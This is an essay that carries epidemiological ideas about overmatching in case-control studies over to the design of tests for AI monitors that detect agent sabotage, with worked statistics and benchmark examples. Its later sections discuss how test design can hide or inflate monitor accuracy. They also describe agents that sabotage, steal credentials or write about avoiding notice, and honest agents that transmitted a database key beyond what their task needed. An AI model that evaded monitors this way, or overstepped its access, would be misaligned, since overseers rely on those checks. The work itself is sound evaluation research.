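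The same adjustment also gives 2.00 with unmatched controls, so matching must help in some other way. *The curse of dimensionality*, a study of childhood diarrhea in Kenya, says the purpose of matching is to increase statistical power by ensuring that every age group has both cases and controls. A group with only one or the other can't be used for comparison. The gain can be small. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio is 1.42 to 2.81 with matching and 1.38 to 2.89 without. Matching matters more for a disease like cancer, because a random sample of healthy people would include few as old as most of the patients.

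Matching can also control for things that are hard to measure. Wacholder, Silverman and colleagues (1992), in *Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies III. Design Options*, give the example of choosing controls from the same neighborhoods as the cases, which makes the groups roughly alike in income and surroundings. Using a patient's identical twin as the control is an extreme version.

### Forms of overmatching

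Wacholder and colleagues use "overmatching" for matching that does harm, either by biasing the result or by making the study less efficient.

Bias arises when researchers match on a step between the exposure and the disease. One example is a study of whether estrogen causes endometrial cancer, which affects the lining of the womb. Estrogen strongly influences endometrial hyperplasia, an overgrowth of that lining and a step between estrogen and the cancer. If every woman with cancer and hyperplasia is matched to a control who also has hyperplasia, the study can no longer measure the harm that estrogen does by causing hyperplasia.

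An invented example shows how severe this can be. Suppose that 10,000 women take estrogen and 2,000 of them develop hyperplasia, while only 500 of 10,000 other women do. Cancer then develops in 4% of women with hyperplasia and 0.2% of women without it, regardless of estrogen. That makes 96 cancers among the users and 39 among the others, an odds ratio of about 2.5. Of the 135 women with cancer, 100 had hyperplasia, including 80 users. If controls are matched on hyperplasia, the 100 controls for these women will also include 80 users, because 80% of cancer-free women with hyperplasia take estrogen. The other 35 cases include 16 users, as do their matched controls. The odds ratio in the matched study is therefore exactly 1, although estrogen caused more than half of the users' cancers.

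Matching on a consequence of the disease can also cause bias. Wacholder and colleagues give no example, but one would be a study of smoking and lung cancer that matched on chronic cough. Many patients would cough because of their cancer. People without lung cancer who have a chronic cough are often smokers, so the controls would include too many smokers, and smoking would look less dangerous than it is.

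Matching on a variable that is correlated with the exposure but has no effect on the disease causes a different problem. The standard example, which Wacholder and colleagues take from Miettinen and Cook, is matching on yellow fingers in a study of smoking and lung cancer. Yellow fingers don't cause cancer, so the estimate isn't biased. But nearly all people with yellow fingers smoke, and most people without them don't, so the case and the control in each pair usually have the same smoking history.

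Pairs in which both people smoked, or neither did, contribute nothing to the estimate. In a pair-by-pair analysis, the odds ratio is the number of pairs in which only the case smoked, divided by the number in which only the control did. If 100 ordinary pairs include 30 of the first kind and 10 of the second, the odds ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.1. If matching on yellow fingers reduces these counts to 6 and 2, the odds ratio is still 3, but the interval widens to about 0.6 to 14.9, and the study can no longer rule out that smoking is harmless.

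The same loss can happen without matching if researchers draw everyone from too uniform a population. Mansournia and colleagues mention studies of diet that use patients' siblings as controls. Siblings share many genes, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may also eat too similarly for the study to detect the effects of diet.

Wacholder and colleagues note that finding matched controls takes money and time, and that a study may have to drop cases it can't match. Mansournia and colleagues note that the same effort could recruit more people who are less closely matched, which might give a more precise answer. They suggest that it is often most practical to match only on age, sex and perhaps one other important variable.

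### Undoing it afterwards

A researcher who adjusts for the wrong variable during the analysis can run the analysis again without it. Matching is harder to reverse because it determines who is in the data. In the estrogen example, the odds ratio is 1 among women with hyperplasia, among women without it, and overall. Neither ignoring the matching nor adjusting for it helps, because the women who would have revealed the difference never entered the study.

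The researchers can recover the correct odds ratio only if they know how common hyperplasia is in the population the women came from. The study sampled 100 of the 2,400 cancer-free women with hyperplasia, so each represents 24 women. It sampled 35 of the 17,465 without hyperplasia, so each represents 499. With these weights, the controls represent 9,904 users and 9,961 non-users, and the odds ratio returns to about 2.5.

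Mansournia and colleagues describe this kind of reweighting for studies of deaths around birth. A convenient control for each death is the next surviving baby born at the same hospital. But a difficult pregnancy can affect the choice of hospital, and the hospital can affect the baby's chance of survival, so matching on hospital may hide part of the effect under study. Researchers could correct for this using total births by date and place, though Mansournia and colleagues say these data are often unreliable or unavailable. Wacholder and colleagues similarly recommend recording the matching variables for everyone considered for a study, including the people turned away, so that researchers can still estimate the effect of those variables.

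### A radiation effect that disappeared

The best-known real case comes from Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant in northwest England. *Cancer mortality and morbidity among workers at the Sellafield plant* (Douglas, Omar and Smith, 1994) followed all 14,282 people who worked there between 1947 and 1975. Leukemia deaths rose with accumulated radiation dose (P = 0.009). The estimated risk per unit of dose was about four times that of adult survivors of the atomic bombs, with a wide margin of error. The estimate was based on only 12 deaths, excluding those from a type of leukemia that radiation isn't known to cause.

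Marsh, Hutton and Binks (2002), in *Removal of radiation dose response effects*, ran a matched case-control study of a company's workers to clarify earlier findings, but their models contradicted those findings. After examining how the matching variables related to dose, they concluded that overmatching was a likely cause of the contradiction.

The overmatching came from matching on the date each worker joined. Doses at the company's plants fell over the decades, as McGeoghegan and Binks show, so a worker's starting date is a good guide to their total dose. Pairing workers who had started at about the same time meant comparing people with similar doses.

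McGeoghegan and Binks studied the same company's workforce and matched their controls on sex, site, type of job and date of birth, but not on joining date. They concluded that leukemia was associated with dose at Sellafield. Their cohort analysis put the excess relative risk among radiation workers there at 7.99 per sievert (90% confidence interval 1.50 to 29.5), so a worker with a total dose of 0.1 sieverts would have about 80% more risk than one with none. This estimate comes from a cohort analysis, not from rematched pairs, so it indicates the size of the effect that the matching hid but isn't a strict before-and-after comparison.

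Joining date seems to resemble yellow fingers in smokers. It correlates with dose, and McGeoghegan and Binks found no significant differences in death rates by year of joining, although there were too few leukemia deaths to test that disease properly. Matching on a variable like this should only make an estimate less precise, but Marsh and colleagues describe overmatching as a source of bias. Measurement error may explain the difference. Wacholder and colleagues say that matching on a correlate of a poorly measured exposure can bias the result, and the plants' dose records came from film badges of varying accuracy.

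Random error in measured doses makes the effect of dose look smaller. In a simple linear model, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the share of the variance in recorded doses that comes from true doses. Suppose true doses have a variance of 10, of which joining date accounts for 9, and badge errors add 1 to the variance of recorded doses. Across all workers, that share is 10/11, so the estimate is about 9% too low. Among workers matched on joining date, true doses have a variance of 1 and badge errors still add 1, so the estimate is 50% too low.

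Alternatively, the plant's early years may have involved some other hazard that causes leukemia. Joining date would then be a genuine confounder, and matching on it would have removed a false association. The surprisingly high risk compared with the bomb survivors makes this somewhat plausible, and McGeoghegan and Binks allow that unidentified factors may have contributed to their own high estimate. Overmatching still seems the better explanation, since radiation is known to cause leukemia and nobody has named the other hazard. But we can't use the matched study's data to determine which explanation is right, because the matching removed most of the variation needed to tell them apart.

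### From patients to transcripts

Most of these ideas have a counterpart in monitor tests.

| Case-control study | Monitor test |
|---|---|
| Disease | Misbehavior |
| Case | Misbehaving transcript |
| Control | Benign transcript |
| Exposure | The monitor's score |
| Odds ratio | AUROC, or the true-positive and false-positive rates |
| Confounder, such as age | Context feature that affects the score and differs between the halves, such as the task |
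| Hyperplasia, a step between exposure and disease | Consequence feature, such as a large file transfer during data theft |
| Yellow fingers, which go along with exposure only | Feature that changes the score but is unrelated to misbehavior, such as a wordy style |
| Patients searching their memories harder than controls do | Artifact, such as a tool label that differs between the halves |
| Source population | Transcripts in deployment |

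One limit of the analogy is the direction of cause and effect. An exposure comes before the disease and may cause it, whereas a monitor's score comes after the misbehavior and should result from it. A large file transfer is therefore both a consequence of the misbehavior (the "disease") and a step on the path to the monitor's score (the "exposure"). As a result, two forms of overmatching that are separate in epidemiology become the same mistake for monitors, which is matching on the evidence the monitor should use.

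Epidemiologists also have a different aim. They want to know whether an exposure causes a disease, and an odds ratio of 2 can be an important discovery. A monitor that flagged 67% of misbehaving transcripts and 50% of benign ones would also have an odds ratio of 2, but an AUROC of only 0.58. Kimi K3, the monitor with few false alarms on MonitoringBench, had an odds ratio of about 246.

Because the evaluator cares about accuracy, context is sometimes worth keeping. A doctor reading a scan may properly consider the patient's age. Similarly, if agents with access to payment systems do misbehave more often, a monitor can reasonably flag them more readily, but a test that matches on access won't measure the accuracy gained by doing so. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have studied how matching affects measured accuracy in such cases.

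In epidemiology, matching on something associated only with the exposure, such as yellow fingers in a study of smoking, wastes data. In a monitor evaluation, it may instead make the monitor look better than it would in deployment. For example, if a monitor gives higher scores to wordy transcripts, pairing wordy transcripts with each other removes a source of noise that would be present in deployment, where the monitor has to compare wordy transcripts with terse ones.

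An evaluator also has far more freedom in choosing controls. Epidemiologists have to find existing healthy people, while an evaluator can run an honest agent on the same task as often as the budget allows. The evaluator can therefore often repair an overmatched set by dropping the harmful matching requirement and generating new benign transcripts. Extra controls are also more useful to an evaluator. Wacholder and colleagues say that going beyond four controls per case usually adds little precision to an odds ratio. But a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would raise only four false alarms, on average, in 400 benign transcripts, so an evaluator would need thousands to measure that rate reliably.

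But new transcripts don't provide a source population. The reweighting in the estrogen example worked because the researchers knew how many women had hyperplasia. A company could count how often a feature appears in its ordinary logs and use that frequency to reweight the benign half of a test. The misbehaving half still has too few natural cases to give reliable weights.

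## What does matching do to a monitor's measured accuracy?

In medicine, the closest counterpart to a monitor's score is a diagnostic marker, a measurement such as the level of a blood protein that helps doctors tell sick people from healthy ones. Statisticians also judge markers by ROC curves and AUROCs, and researchers often match healthy controls to patients when they test one. Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, found that matching without adjusting for the matched features can bias measures of accuracy, just as it biases odds ratios.

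*Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) uses a simulation to show where the bias comes from. The simulated marker separates sick from healthy people equally well at two study centers, but its readings run higher at one of them. If the center with higher readings also has a larger share of sick people (83% of its sample, against 36% at the other), a single ROC curve for the pooled data looks better than the curve at either center, because the readings partly reflect which center a person comes from, and that helps predict who is sick. If half of each sample is sick, the pooled curve looks worse than the curve at either center, because some healthy people at the center with higher readings score above sick people at the other.

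Matching on center produces the second situation because it gives the sick and healthy groups the same mix of centers. The difference in readings between centers no longer inflates the marker's measured accuracy, but it still adds noise to the pooled comparison.

### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Statisticians call a feature like the center a covariate. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, propose drawing a separate ROC curve at each value of the covariate and averaging the curves, with weights taken from the cases. For a monitor test, the covariate-adjusted curve at a false-positive rate *f* is

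$$\text{AROC}(f)=\sum_z w_z\,\text{ROC}_z(f).$$

Here $w_z$ is the share of misbehaving transcripts in which the feature has the value *z*. $\text{ROC}_z(f)$ is the true-positive rate among those transcripts when the threshold flags a share *f* of the benign transcripts with the same value. (For a feature that varies continuously, an integral replaces the sum.)

Suppose that 75% of the misbehaving transcripts come from software tasks and 25% from email tasks. With thresholds that flag 5% of the benign transcripts in each group, the monitor catches 40% of the misbehavior in software tasks and 80% in email tasks. The adjusted true-positive rate is then 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80, or 50%.

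The area under this curve is the probability that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random benign one with the same value of the feature. The within-pair AUROC estimates this probability when the pairs match on that feature.

Janes and colleagues don't think this area is a very useful summary for doctors, who never have to decide which of two people is sick. They prefer the adjusted true-positive rate at a chosen false-positive rate, which also suits monitors better. But achieving that rate requires a separate threshold for each value of the feature. A company could easily set one threshold for software tasks and another for email, but if it uses the same threshold everywhere, it won't get the accuracy that the adjusted curve shows.

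Matching doesn't change the adjusted curve, as Janes and Pepe point out, because it only affects the number of benign transcripts at each value. An evaluator can therefore estimate the same curve from an unmatched set if it has enough benign transcripts at the values where misbehavior occurs.

### A worked example

Suppose a monitor's score is *S* = *T* + *A*, where *A* is the part due to one feature of the transcript, the number of files the agent opened beyond those it needed for the task, and *T* is the part due to everything else. Within both the benign and the misbehaving transcripts, *T* and *A* are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Only their averages differ between the two classes.

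| | Mean of *T* | Mean of *A* | Mean of *S* | Variance of *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Misbehaving | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the separation comes from *A*. When two sets of scores follow bell curves with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, the difference between a random score from each set also follows a bell curve. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive,

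$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Inácio, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Gayoso-Diz (2020), in *Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests*, give an equivalent formula.

Without matching, the monitor's AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-0}{\sqrt{2+2}}\right)=\Phi(1)=0.84.$$

Now an evaluator pairs each misbehaving transcript with a benign one that has exactly the same *A*. The misbehaving transcripts stay as they were. In the benign half, *T* still averages 0, but *A* now averages 1.5, so *S* averages 1.5 as well. Within a pair, *A* is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving only the difference in *T*. That difference has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2, so the within-pair AUROC is

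$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right)=\Phi(0.35)=0.64.$$

If the evaluator ignores the pairs and compares every misbehaving transcript with every benign one, *A* no longer cancels. The means still differ by only 0.5, but each score has its full variance of 2, so the pooled AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2-1.5}{\sqrt{2+2}}\right)=\Phi(0.25)=0.60.$$

Matching also raises the false-positive rate. A threshold that flags 5% of unmatched benign transcripts is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean. The standard deviation of *S* is √2, or 1.41, so the threshold is 2.33. The matched benign transcripts have a mean of 1.5, so the same threshold is only (2.33 − 1.5)/1.41 = 0.58 standard deviations above their mean, and 28% of them exceed it. The monitor catches 41% of the misbehaving transcripts in both designs, because those transcripts haven't changed.

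This happens because the evaluator has chosen unusual benign transcripts. Half of the matched ones have an *A* above 1.5, compared with about 7% of ordinary ones. Half of all the misbehavior transcripts are also in that range, but an unmatched set of 1,000 benign transcripts would contain only about 67 to compare them with. Matching therefore helps an evaluator who wants the adjusted curve, and Janes and Pepe found that in many settings it is the most efficient way to choose controls based on a covariate.

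### Within-pair and pooled AUROC

The pooled figure of 0.60 is hard to interpret because it measures neither the monitor's accuracy on ordinary transcripts, which is 0.84, nor its accuracy with *A* held fixed, which is 0.64. Brentnall, Cuzick and colleagues (2014) note in *A concordance index for matched case-control studies with applications in cancer risk* that researchers sometimes report the pooled figure from matched studies anyway, and that it tends to be too close to 0.5 when the matched feature affects the score.

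One of their examples is breast density, the share of a mammogram that looks white. It is one of the strongest risk factors for breast cancer, and younger women have denser breasts. In a study of 72 women with cancer and 486 without, balanced on age, the pooled AUROC of density was 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.61), so density might have been no better than chance. Comparing only women in the same age group raised the AUROC to 0.60 (0.53 to 0.67).

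The gap was larger for a lung cancer risk score developed on 579 patients, each matched to two controls by age and sex. The pooled AUROC was about 0.7 and the within-group AUROC was 0.80. Two other datasets, not matched on age, had given pooled AUROCs close to 0.8. The within-group AUROC may agree with these partly by luck, because tracking age also raises a risk score's AUROC in an unmatched dataset. In the worked example, the unmatched and within-pair figures are far apart.

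An evaluator who matches on a feature that the monitor ignores loses precision by comparing only partners. If both methods use the same 100 pairs and the score is no better than guessing, the standard error is 0.050 for the within-pair AUROC and 0.041 for the pooled one. The pooled method makes 10,000 comparisons and the within-pair method makes only 100. Brentnall and colleagues seem to have overlooked this loss. They say that the within-pair figure is more precise even when the matched feature is unrelated to the score, but their calculation compares *n* pairs, which contain 2*n* people, with an unmatched study of only *n* people.

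Matching each case to more controls reduces this loss. Brentnall and colleagues also describe a version for several controls per case, which calculates the share of its own controls that each case outscores, then averages those shares across cases. If a group also has several cases, each can be compared with every control in the group. An evaluator could do this within each task in MonitoringBench, which balances the two classes by task without pairing individual transcripts.

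A single within-pair figure can also hide variation. The lung cancer score had an AUROC of 0.84 among people under 70 and 0.74 among older people, so Brentnall and colleagues recommend reporting both. If a monitor works well on software tasks and badly on email, separate figures for each would also be useful.

### Two readings of the same numbers

In the worked example, agents that misbehaved opened more unnecessary files. This could be an artifact of the evaluators' instructions, which may have told the attacking agent, but not the honest one, to explore its surroundings thoroughly. A real saboteur wouldn't have those instructions, so the AUROC of 0.84 would be inflated. If real agents all open about the same number of unnecessary files, *A* adds nothing to the score and the monitor's AUROC in deployment will be 0.64. If the number still varies but is unrelated to misbehavior, *A* adds noise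 and the AUROC will be 0.60.

Alternatively, the extra files could be a consequence of the misbehavior, because an agent has to search for something worth sabotaging. In that case, a real saboteur would do the same, so 0.84 is the monitor's real accuracy and both matched figures leave out most of its skill. Considine (2019) warns in *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* that matching can also make valid medical markers look worse than they are.

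If the extra files are a consequence of sabotage, the adjusted curve shows how the monitor performs when it is used in a strange way. Keeping false positives at 5% for each value of *A* requires a threshold of *A* + 1.645, so an agent with *A* = 0 would trigger an alarm at a score of 1.645, while one with *A* = 3 would need a score of 4.645. Agents that had searched through more files they didn't need would have to score higher to trigger an alarm. Thresholds like these make sense when the feature is the type of task, but not when it is a sign of sabotage.

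The 28% false-positive rate can also be interpreted in two ways. If the extra files are a consequence of the sabotage, the rate applies only to a small group of honest agents that happen to behave like saboteurs. A company would want to know about those agents, but it would still see false alarms on only 5% of its benign transcripts overall. If the extra files come from instructions to explore, and the company gives its own honest agents the same instructions, then 28% is closer to the rate it should expect.

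The scores and file counts are the same under both readings, so an evaluator has to choose between them using knowledge of how the transcripts came about. A matched set also contains less information than an unmatched one. With enough unmatched transcripts, an evaluator can calculate both 0.84 and 0.64. With the matched set, they can calculate only 0.64 and 0.60, and they would need separate data on how many extra files agents open in ordinary benign work to recover 0.84.

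### When matching reverses a ranking

A second monitor in this example ignores the extra files. Its mean scores in the two classes differ by 0.7 standard deviations. Matching on *A* doesn't affect it, so its AUROC is Φ(0.7/√2), or 0.69, in both designs.

| | Unmatched | Matched, pooled | Matched, within-pair or adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Second monitor, AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
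| First monitor, misbehavior caught at 5% false positives | 41% | 10% | 13% |
| Second monitor, misbehavior caught at 5% false positives | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The first monitor is clearly better on the unmatched set and worse on the matched one. If the extra files are an artifact, the matched set gives the right ranking, since the first monitor will score at most 0.64 in deployment. If the files are a consequence of the misbehavior, a company that relies on the matched set will choose a monitor that catches 17% of it over one that catches 41%.

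Reversals like this also occur with medical markers. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng, Pepe and colleagues, 2012) compared matched and unmatched designs using simulated data and data from a study on identifying critically ill patients. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two markers. It also made single markers look less accurate than they were and exaggerated, by a factor of 2 to 10, how much a marker improved predictions based on known risk factors. These biases were especially large when the marker was highly correlated with the matched risk factors.

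Matching can make a marker look worse alone but better as an addition to known risk factors, because it also makes those risk factors useless for prediction. Suppose the extra files are a consequence of misbehavior, and a company already has a simple script that counts them. On unmatched transcripts, the script's AUROC is Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.856. A model that combines the script's count with the first monitor's score can subtract *A* from *S* to isolate *T*, and then give *T* and *A* their best weights. The two classes are then √(1.5² + 0.5²) = 1.58 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.868, little more than 0.01 above the script alone.

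Both halves of the matched set have the same counts, so the script does no better than chance on it, with an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the monitor raises the AUROC to 0.64. This apparent improvement of 0.14 is about eleven times the real one. A company that used this test to decide whether an expensive monitor was worth running alongside the script would greatly overestimate the monitor's value.

The matched set would still help this company choose which monitor to add to its script. Adding the second monitor raises the AUROC from 0.856 to 0.879, which is more than the first monitor achieves. The within-pair comparison correctly favors the second monitor because the script already supplies all the first monitor's information about extra files. The second monitor is therefore better for a company that already counts the files, although the first is better for a company that will use only one monitor.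 The within-pair comparison won't identify the better addition for every pair of monitors, however. Janes and Pepe say it is easy to find markers that perform well after adjustment but add little to the covariate, and markers that do the opposite.

Michael Pencina, a biostatistician, thinks this bias may help explain why some heart disease markers look promising in matched studies and then disappoint in cohort studies. Age strongly predicts heart disease, but matching on it removes that predictive power from the study, so a new marker seems to contribute more than it does. In the interview *Caution Is Needed in the Interpretation of Added Value of Biomarkers* (Pencina, 2012), he recommends matching on as few variables as possible or adjusting for the bias afterwards.

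Choosing participants from a narrow group can have a similar effect without any matching. Pencina mentions two papers with opposite conclusions about whether similar markers improved predictions. He attributes the difference to the participants' ages, which spanned forty years in one paper and only four in the other. Testing a new monitor on transcripts from a single type of task could be similarly misleading about how much it adds to simpler checks.

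### A hip-fracture detector that stopped working

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) shows how far measured accuracy can fall as matching becomes stricter. The team trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system and suspected that it might be using clues other than broken bones. Similar models could identify the scanner from the image alone (AUROC 1.00), as well as whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79). Most of the background variables in the study were also associated with fractures.

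The researchers then tested the fracture model on the same 207 X-rays with fractures, each time using a different set of X-rays without fractures for comparison.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 | 0.62–0.72 |
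| Matched on all of these and on hospital variables such as scanner and department | 0.52 | 0.46–0.58 |

The false-positive rate rose much as it does in the worked example. At almost the same threshold, the model flagged 23% of the randomly chosen X-rays without fractures and 63% of the fully matched ones. It caught about three quarters of the fractures in both tests.

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, from patient and hospital features. An evaluator who matched only on age and sex, the obvious choices, would have missed this.

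The last step may have gone too far, because some of the matched variables may be consequences of the fracture. A broken hip hurts, and a doctor who suspects one is more likely to send the patient to the emergency department and mark the X-ray as urgent. By matching on these variables, the researchers compared people who had fractures with people whose doctors had similar reasons to suspect one, which is a harder test than the model would face on ordinary X-rays.

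Still, a model that could detect fractures should have done well on the matched test. A broken bone looks broken whether or not the X-ray order was urgent, so matching on urgency shouldn't remove the evidence in the bone. In the estrogen example, by contrast, matching on hyperplasia removed almost the whole route by which estrogen caused cancer. Badgeley and colleagues also applied the procedure to another team's hip-fracture model, trained on Australian X-rays, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That test was easier, since it had fewer variables to match and they were more weakly associated with fractures, but it shows that matching doesn't necessarily lower a good detector's score.

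The New York model also had technical limitations. The researchers shrank every image to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased fine fracture lines, and reduced each image to ten numbers before predicting fractures. They also used software to extract diagnoses from doctors' notes, so some labels were probably wrong.

The AUROC of 0.52 may be slightly too low as well, because it appears to be a pooled figure. If the matched variables contributed as much noise as *A* does in the worked example, the within-pair AUROC would be 0.53, and the top of the confidence interval would rise from 0.58 to 0.61. The model might therefore have had a little real skill.

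There is weak further evidence of skill at detecting fractures. Adding the image to a model that used patient and hospital variables raised its AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91. However, the hospital variables alone had reached 0.89, and adding the image to those brought no improvement. The model with both sets of variables was evidently not making the best use of them, so its gain may not have come from detecting fractures in the image.

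The last step therefore seems justified as a test of whether the model could detect the fractures themselves. But 0.77 is the better estimate of how well the model would sort X-rays by itself in the same hospitals, where clues about patients and scanners would still help. Badgeley and colleagues also point out that a radiologist who already knows the patient's age and symptoms may treat the model's score as independent evidence and count the same facts twice. When the researchers simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

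## Which features should be matched and which left free?

The strictest test of the hip-fracture model is hard to interpret because its matched variables included both age, which came before the fracture, and pain, which probably came from it. An evaluator deciding what to match in a monitor test likewise has to work out why each feature differs between the misbehavior and benign examples.

### A causal diagram of a test transcript

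In a causal diagram, an arrow from *P* to *Q* means that changing *P* would change *Q* in at least one case. *Causal Diagrams* (Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto, 2020) points out that leaving an arrow out is a strong assumption, because it rules out an effect in every case.

The context of a transcript includes the task, the model and the tools supplied. It influences what the agent does, and it can also influence the score directly, for example if a monitor is more suspicious of server work than of essays. The construction procedure covers everything the evaluators do to produce the two halves, such as prompting, coaching, selecting and editing. It determines which transcripts contain misbehavior, and it leaves artifacts. The misbehavior then has consequences of its own, such as extra steps or an unexplained file transfer. A monitor sees the context, the artifacts and the consequences together,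 so misbehaving transcripts can get higher scores by three routes:

$$\text{behavior}\leftarrow\text{context}\rightarrow\text{score}$$

$$\text{behavior}\leftarrow\text{construction}\rightarrow\text{artifacts}\rightarrow\text{score}$$

$$\text{behavior}\rightarrow\text{consequences}\rightarrow\text{score}$$

A monitor detects what the agent did only when it tells examples apart by their consequences. Designers should therefore match the context, remove artifacts at their source, and let the consequences differ.

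Context is best matched before the agent runs. If evaluators run every task both with and without sabotage, the task can't affect which half of the set a transcript belongs to, much as randomization in a drug trial stops a patient's health from affecting who gets the drug. This works only if they keep the balance afterwards. Throwing out failed attacks, for example, leaves the sabotage half with too many transcripts from tasks where sabotage is easy.

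Timing also helps to separate context from consequences. The tools and files available to an agent and its time limit are context, but the tools it uses, the files it opens and the time it takes may be consequences.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022), a study of text classifiers, provides another test, which is whether changing a feature would change the correct label. Replacing the director's name in a positive film review leaves the review positive, but removing "not" from a sentence can stop it from contradicting another sentence. Similarly, renaming a tool in a transcript of sabotage leaves the sabotage in place, but removing the transfer of a stolen database removes the theft. Evaluators shouldn't match on features that determine the label, such as that transfer.

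This test misses some consequences of a plan to misbehave, though. If an agent searches a server for something to damage, deleting the search from the transcript leaves the damage in place, but the search is still a consequence of the plan and good evidence of it.

### Length

Length is difficult because it depends on the task, on the behavior and on the editing. The benign runs in *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* had more characters than the attacks despite taking fewer steps, and the tool counts show where the extra characters came from. Benign runs called a text editor 6.4 times on average and attacks called it 5.1 times, and each call involved about 4,000 characters. The additional calls put about 5,100 more characters into the average benign run, which is more than the whole gap of about 3,700. (The attacks made up some of the difference with more calls to the command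 line.)

The counts are compatible with three explanations. Honest agents may use the editor more, the human guidance given to the attacking agent may have steered it toward the command line, and editing the attacks may have removed calls that only checked a file.

Matching on length could cause two kinds of error at once. Some of the extra steps are the sabotage itself, so requiring equal step counts hides evidence, as matching on hyperplasia did in the estrogen study. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias to include controlling for a "descending proxy", a variable that lies further down the causal chain than the intermediate step and stands in for it. The total number of steps is such a proxy for the number of steps spent on sabotage.

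Length can also change a monitor's score for reasons unrelated to misbehavior, as Yang and colleagues found with long benign transcripts. Matching on length hides this error, which the monitor would still make in deployment. Matching can therefore make the monitor look worse by removing evidence or better by removing noise, and it's hard to predict which effect will be larger.

Collecting more pairs won't solve the problem of hidden evidence. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment* notes that the bias from controlling an intermediate variable doesn't depend on sample size, whereas the precision lost by controlling an irrelevant one does. An evaluator should give both halves of a pair the same step limit and the same editing, preferably none, and accept whatever lengths result.

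### Reading a credentials file

An agent that opens a file of passwords may be stealing them, may need one to do its job, or may be honest but careless. When Kucukkurt and Elasky used a language model to screen their 550 benign runs, they replaced 12 that looked too suspicious. In nine of these, the agent had read a sensitive database key and then, without being told to, used it in ways the task didn't require, for example by building a "sync" feature that transmitted it.

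Kucukkurt and Elasky dropped these runs because a monitor that flagged them would arguably be right. That is reasonable for labeling, but it also makes the benign half cleaner than ordinary honest work. Kimi K3 had 13 false alarms on the final set, a false-positive rate of 2.4%. If the original 12 runs had stayed in and Kimi K3 had flagged them all, it could have had as many as 25 false alarms, or 4.5%.

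The opposite mistake would be to require every benign partner of a credential theft to read the credentials too. This is the hyperplasia kind of overmatching, because reading the credentials is part of the theft. The evaluator should instead match the opportunity by giving both agents the same credentials file and the same permission to open it. Some tasks should also give an honest agent a good reason to read the file, so that the monitor has to judge whether the agent needed the credentials. If the company tells its own agents never to open the file, the honest agents in the test should have that instruction too.

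Ordinary mistakes raise the same issue. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), one human researcher, standing in for a misaligned AI, carried out ten experiments honestly and then repeated them, aiming for a wrong conclusion. The resulting 10 benign and 12 sabotaged records shared the same researcher and research questions. Auditors were told not to count reasonable errors that left the main conclusion intact, so finding a flaw wasn't enough. After 90 minutes with AI assistance, they had an AUROC of 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77).

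If Shenoy and colleagues had removed every mistake from the honest records, any flaw would have revealed the sabotage, and the auditors would probably have scored much higher. Matching too closely would also have undermined the test. In one experiment, the researcher weakened a result by training a model on 10,000 examples instead of the 20,000 used in the honest version. Requiring training sets of equal size would have removed that sabotage.

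The design leaves a possible artifact. The researcher had the honest results before starting each sabotaged version, so they had already solved the practical problems once, and the sabotaged work might contain fewer false starts. A second honest run of each experiment would give auditors a fairer comparison.

### Suspicious words in the reasoning

If an agent's written reasoning contains "I must finish the side task without anyone noticing", the words may come from a real plan or from the elicitation prompt. Hiding the prompt from the monitor, as METR does, doesn't help if the agent repeats phrases from it.

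A saboteur in deployment could also write about avoiding notice, and that would be some of the best evidence a monitor could find. Deleting every mention of secrecy, or keeping only the misbehaving transcripts that contain none, would be overmatching because it removes a consequence of the misbehavior. But a real saboteur has no obvious reason to use the evaluators' term "side task", so leaving that phrase in would credit a monitor for recognizing the test.

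Changing the prompt is safer than editing the reasoning. An evaluator can describe the harmful goal in ordinary language, use several differently worded prompts, and run the agent again. If a monitor's score depends heavily on the wording, the monitor is probably detecting the prompt rather than the misbehavior.

METR labels its prompted and unprompted examples of misbehavior separately, so an evaluator can check whether a phrase common in the prompted transcripts ever appears in the unprompted ones. The comparison is imperfect because the unprompted examples mostly show agents getting around the constraints of a task, and these agents may have less to hide than a saboteur.

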